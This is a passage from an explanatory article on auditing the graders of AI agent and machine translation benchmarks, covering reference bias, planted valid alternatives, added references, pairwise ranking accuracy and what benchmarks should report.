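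| Add references one at a time | How many references the ranking needs before it settles | Valid paths missing from the whole pool | A large pool of checked paths |
| Plant valid alternatives | Particular kinds of valid path that the grader rejects | Kinds that nobody planted, and how often agents use any of them | A test environment that can run and reset |
| Count reversed pairs | Whether the errors change the ranking | Lost credit that leaves the order alone | Corrected scores for every agent |

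### Changing the reference

If replacing one correct reference with another changes a grader's verdict on the same run, the verdict depends partly on the reference. Kim and colleagues' REBEAL benchmark tested translation metrics by swapping in damaged references, but human graders can be tested by swapping references too.

In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) used 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations, each with four professional reference translations. Twenty English speakers, in four groups of five, rated how much of the reference's meaning each translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). All the groups rated the same translations, but each group saw a different reference.

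| Reference | Average human rating (1–5) | BLEU (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

One machine translation, "But all this is beyond the control of you", received an average score of 3.4 from the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control", but only 2.0 from the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself".

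The averages alone can't show how much of the difference came from the references, because the groups contained different people and one group may have been stricter. Fomicheva and Specia also measured agreement between pairs of raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.373 for raters with the same reference and 0.330 for raters with different ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Five bilingual raters who all worked from the Chinese source agreed at only 0.336. The study used sentences whose references differed most in their similarity to the machine's output, so the effect on ordinary text is probably smaller. A better design would separate the raters' strictness from the effect of the reference by giving every rater all four references, each for a different quarter of the sentences.

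Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, re-evaluated German-to-English translations from the 2019 WMT contest. The contest's raters had compared translations with a reference, and had scored Facebook's system about as highly as a second human translation. Toral instead showed evaluators the German source and the competing translations, with no reference marked as correct. Two professional translators preferred the second human translation to Facebook's, one by 46% to 34% and the other by 57% to 35%, with the rest ties.

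This suggests that the reference had hidden the human translation's advantage, but Toral also gave the evaluators more context and used professional translators, and either change could explain the result. A third evaluator, who was not a translator, preferred the machine translation by 66% to 19%, also without a reference. The choice of judges may matter as much in an audit as hiding the reference. Toral also cites *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) as evidence against reference bias in human raters, so the size of the effect is still in dispute.

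The test is easier with a program that compares tool calls, because the program gives the same verdict every time and the runs already exist. If the shop's author had recorded X's three calls instead of the original four, exact matching by name would pass X and fail Y, the opposite of the result with the original reference. With a model judge, testers should grade each run several times with each reference, since the verdict may also vary by chance.

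### Scoring independent expert paths

Another way to test a reference set is to have experts complete the tasks without seeing it, then grade their work as if it came from an agent. Dreyer and Marcu tested HyTER's networks this way, using independent human translations. Experts' paths are usually valid, so most rejections point to a gap in the references. Someone should still run each path and check the result, because experts make mistakes and a recorded path may stop working when a website changes.

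In Toral's data, the second human translation scored 21.9 BLEU against the contest's reference, while Facebook's system scored 35.9. Yet the two translators preferred the second human translation to both the system's version and the reference. When a benchmark ranks its own experts below the agents it tests, its designers should check the references before concluding that the agents are better.

A good result is less informative, because people and agents often work differently. A reference set can accept every expert's path and still reject common agent paths. *Agentic Reward Modeling* mentions an OSWorld-Verified run that failed because the agent used shell commands for something the test's author expected it to do through the graphical interface. Checking the test against the path of an expert who works with a mouse would not have revealed that gap.

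### Adding references one at a time

Testers can also add valid paths to the reference set in stages and grade the same runs at each stage. Plotting every agent's score by stage shows when the ranking stops changing.

Suppose that all of A's and B's runs attempted a single task and that the audit had identified three common routes among the valid mismatches:

| References accepted | A | B | Leader |
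|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 620 | 660 | B by 40 |
| Plus a route used in 20 of B's runs | 620 | 680 | B by 60 |
| Plus a route used in 100 of A's runs | 720 | 680 | A by 40 |
| Plus a route used in 40 of A's runs and 14 of B's | 760 | 694 | A by 66 |
| Every valid path | 772 | 694 | A by 78 |

The first extra reference increases coverage but makes the measured gap between the agents less accurate, because it helps only the agent that was already ahead. The result depends on the order in which references are added, so testers should repeat the calculation in many random orders and plot the average and the spread.

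A flat curve doesn't prove that the set is complete, because the new references may just resemble the old ones, as ordinary translations by people with the same habits tend to. The set should therefore include valid paths from every agent in the comparison. Testers should also watch the false positive rate as the set grows, especially if the grader can combine parts of different references.

### Planting valid alternatives

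Testers can write unusual paths themselves, instead of waiting for agents to take them, and run them to confirm that they work. The grader should accept every path that works. In the shop example, a tester could run X's three calls on a copy of the database, check that the refund and email are correct, and submit the run for grading.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NFTBench*, did this for agents that handle non-fungible tokens, which are digital records of ownership on a blockchain. They altered reference solutions for 213 test tasks in four ways. A program ran each altered version and kept it only if every transaction succeeded and every account ended in the same state as with the reference. Of 391 candidates, 366 passed:

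| Change to the reference solution | Alternatives kept |
|---|---|
| Look up accounts and contracts first | 213 |
| Simulate each transaction before sending it | 111 |
| Use a different function to transfer a token | 32 |
| Swap two independent transactions | 10 |

All three of the benchmark's graders accepted all 366 alternatives. This is only partly reassuring, because 324 of them just add a lookup or a simulation, which changes nothing on the blockchain. Exact path matching would have rejected them all, while any grader that checks the result should accept them easily. The filter also removed any alternative that reached a different but equally acceptable final state, so the test can't show whether the graders would accept one.

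A grader that passes everything would get a perfect score on this test, so testers need to plant faulty runs as well. Wang and colleagues planted 1,357 violations. In 254 of these, a run gave someone permission to move the user's assets and then immediately withdrew that permission. A grader that examines the whole run detected all 254, while one that compares the state before and after the run missed 239.

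*Back to Basics* uses a simpler method that works with human recordings. Each valid recording serves as a run that should pass, and a copy cut off just before the last required step serves as a run that should fail. These near misses are a harder test than obviously broken runs, because a lenient grader could wrongly pass them.

### Counting reversed pairs

Once every agent has a corrected score, testers can calculate *pairwise ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs of agents that the grader puts in the correct order. A set of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Lù and colleagues' success rates allow this calculation for three web benchmarks, taking the experts' order as correct:

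| Benchmark | Pairs the experts separated | Same order under the rules | Reversed | Tied under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| WorkArena++ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules got 9 of the 14 pairs right, or 64%. Guessing would get about half right. But in some of these pairs the two agents were nearly equal, and reversing them matters much less than reversing two agents that are far apart.

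*Soft pairwise accuracy*, which Lavie and colleagues used to compare translation metrics, takes this into account. Each pair scores

1 − |*P*(people) − *P*(grader)|

where each *P* is the estimated probability that the first system is better, according to people's ratings or the grader's scores. If the ratings give A a 55% chance of being better and the grader gives it 45%, the pair scores 0.9, although the order has changed. If the figures are 99% and 5%, it scores 0.06. Most of the translations in that contest had two sets of human ratings, which lets researchers treat one set as if it came from a metric and see how well it predicts the other. An agent benchmark could do the same with two groups of reviewers. If the groups agree with each other on only 90% of pairs, it makes little sense to fault a grader that also gets 90%.

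A grader can make many errors and still rarely reverse the ranking of two models. In NFTBench, a grader that checked only the final state passed 63 runs that the full grader had failed. Switching between the graders reversed the order of two of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, and both pairs were neighbours in the ranking.

### When reviewers disagree about the rules

Reviewers of the airline tasks could reasonably disagree about whether the policy lets an agent upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change the flight. Averaging their votes would give a number that is correct under neither reading. It is better to mark such runs as disputed, write down the competing readings, and calculate the ranking under each.

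Suppose 15 of A's 40 valid mismatches depend on a permissive reading of a rule and none of B's do:

| Reading of the rule | A | B | Gap | 95% margin from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 772 | 694 | 78 | 42 |
| Strict | 715 | 694 | 21 | 38 |

Agent A clearly leads under the permissive reading, but the two agents are too close to separate under the strict one. A company that would accept the workaround can use the first row, and one that would forbid it can use the second.

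The reference may depend on a disputed reading of the task. In two NFTBench tasks, the agent must cancel some permissions and "leave the collection's transfers locked". The reference solutions unlock the transfers, cancel the permissions and relock the transfers. One human reviewer rejected the label that marks both requests as feasible. One of the paper's authors then decided that the lock mattered only at the end, and kept the label. If the transfers must stay locked throughout, an agent that follows the reference breaks the rule, and one that declines the task may be right. Testers would then have to reclassify runs that match the reference as well as runs that don't.

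Reviewers may also be unable to decide whether a run is valid because its record is incomplete. In Dong and colleagues' audit, 5 of the 150 runs remained unclear. Testers can calculate the ranking twice, first counting all such runs as valid and then counting none, to check whether the order changes.

### What a benchmark should report

*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, shows that this kind of reporting is feasible. It reports that its model judge wrongly fails 1.9% of the grading criteria that a run meets and wrongly passes 1.3% of those it doesn't, and advises caution about gaps of less than one percentage point. Each task has about four criteria. If a run must meet every criterion to pass and the errors are independent, the judge would wrongly fail about 7.5% of perfect runs. Benchmarks should therefore also report error rates for whole runs.

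An overall rate can also hide large differences between types of task. Figures in *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) show that the rule-based graders in AgentRewardBench had a false negative rate of 8% on WorkArena and 62% on WorkArena++.

A benchmark that uses references should publish:

- the matching rule, the number of references per task, and which people or models wrote them
- each agent's matches and mismatches, how many of each the reviewers judged, and how many were valid
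- each agent's false negative and false positive rates, with confidence intervals and a breakdown by type of task
- the ranking before and after correction, marking pairs that are too close to separate
- separate rankings for each reasonable reading of a disputed rule
- the full record of every run, including screenshots and tool outputs, so that others can repeat the judgments

The benchmark's maintainers should also record the date of the audit and sample again when they add an agent, because its paths may differ from any they have already checked.
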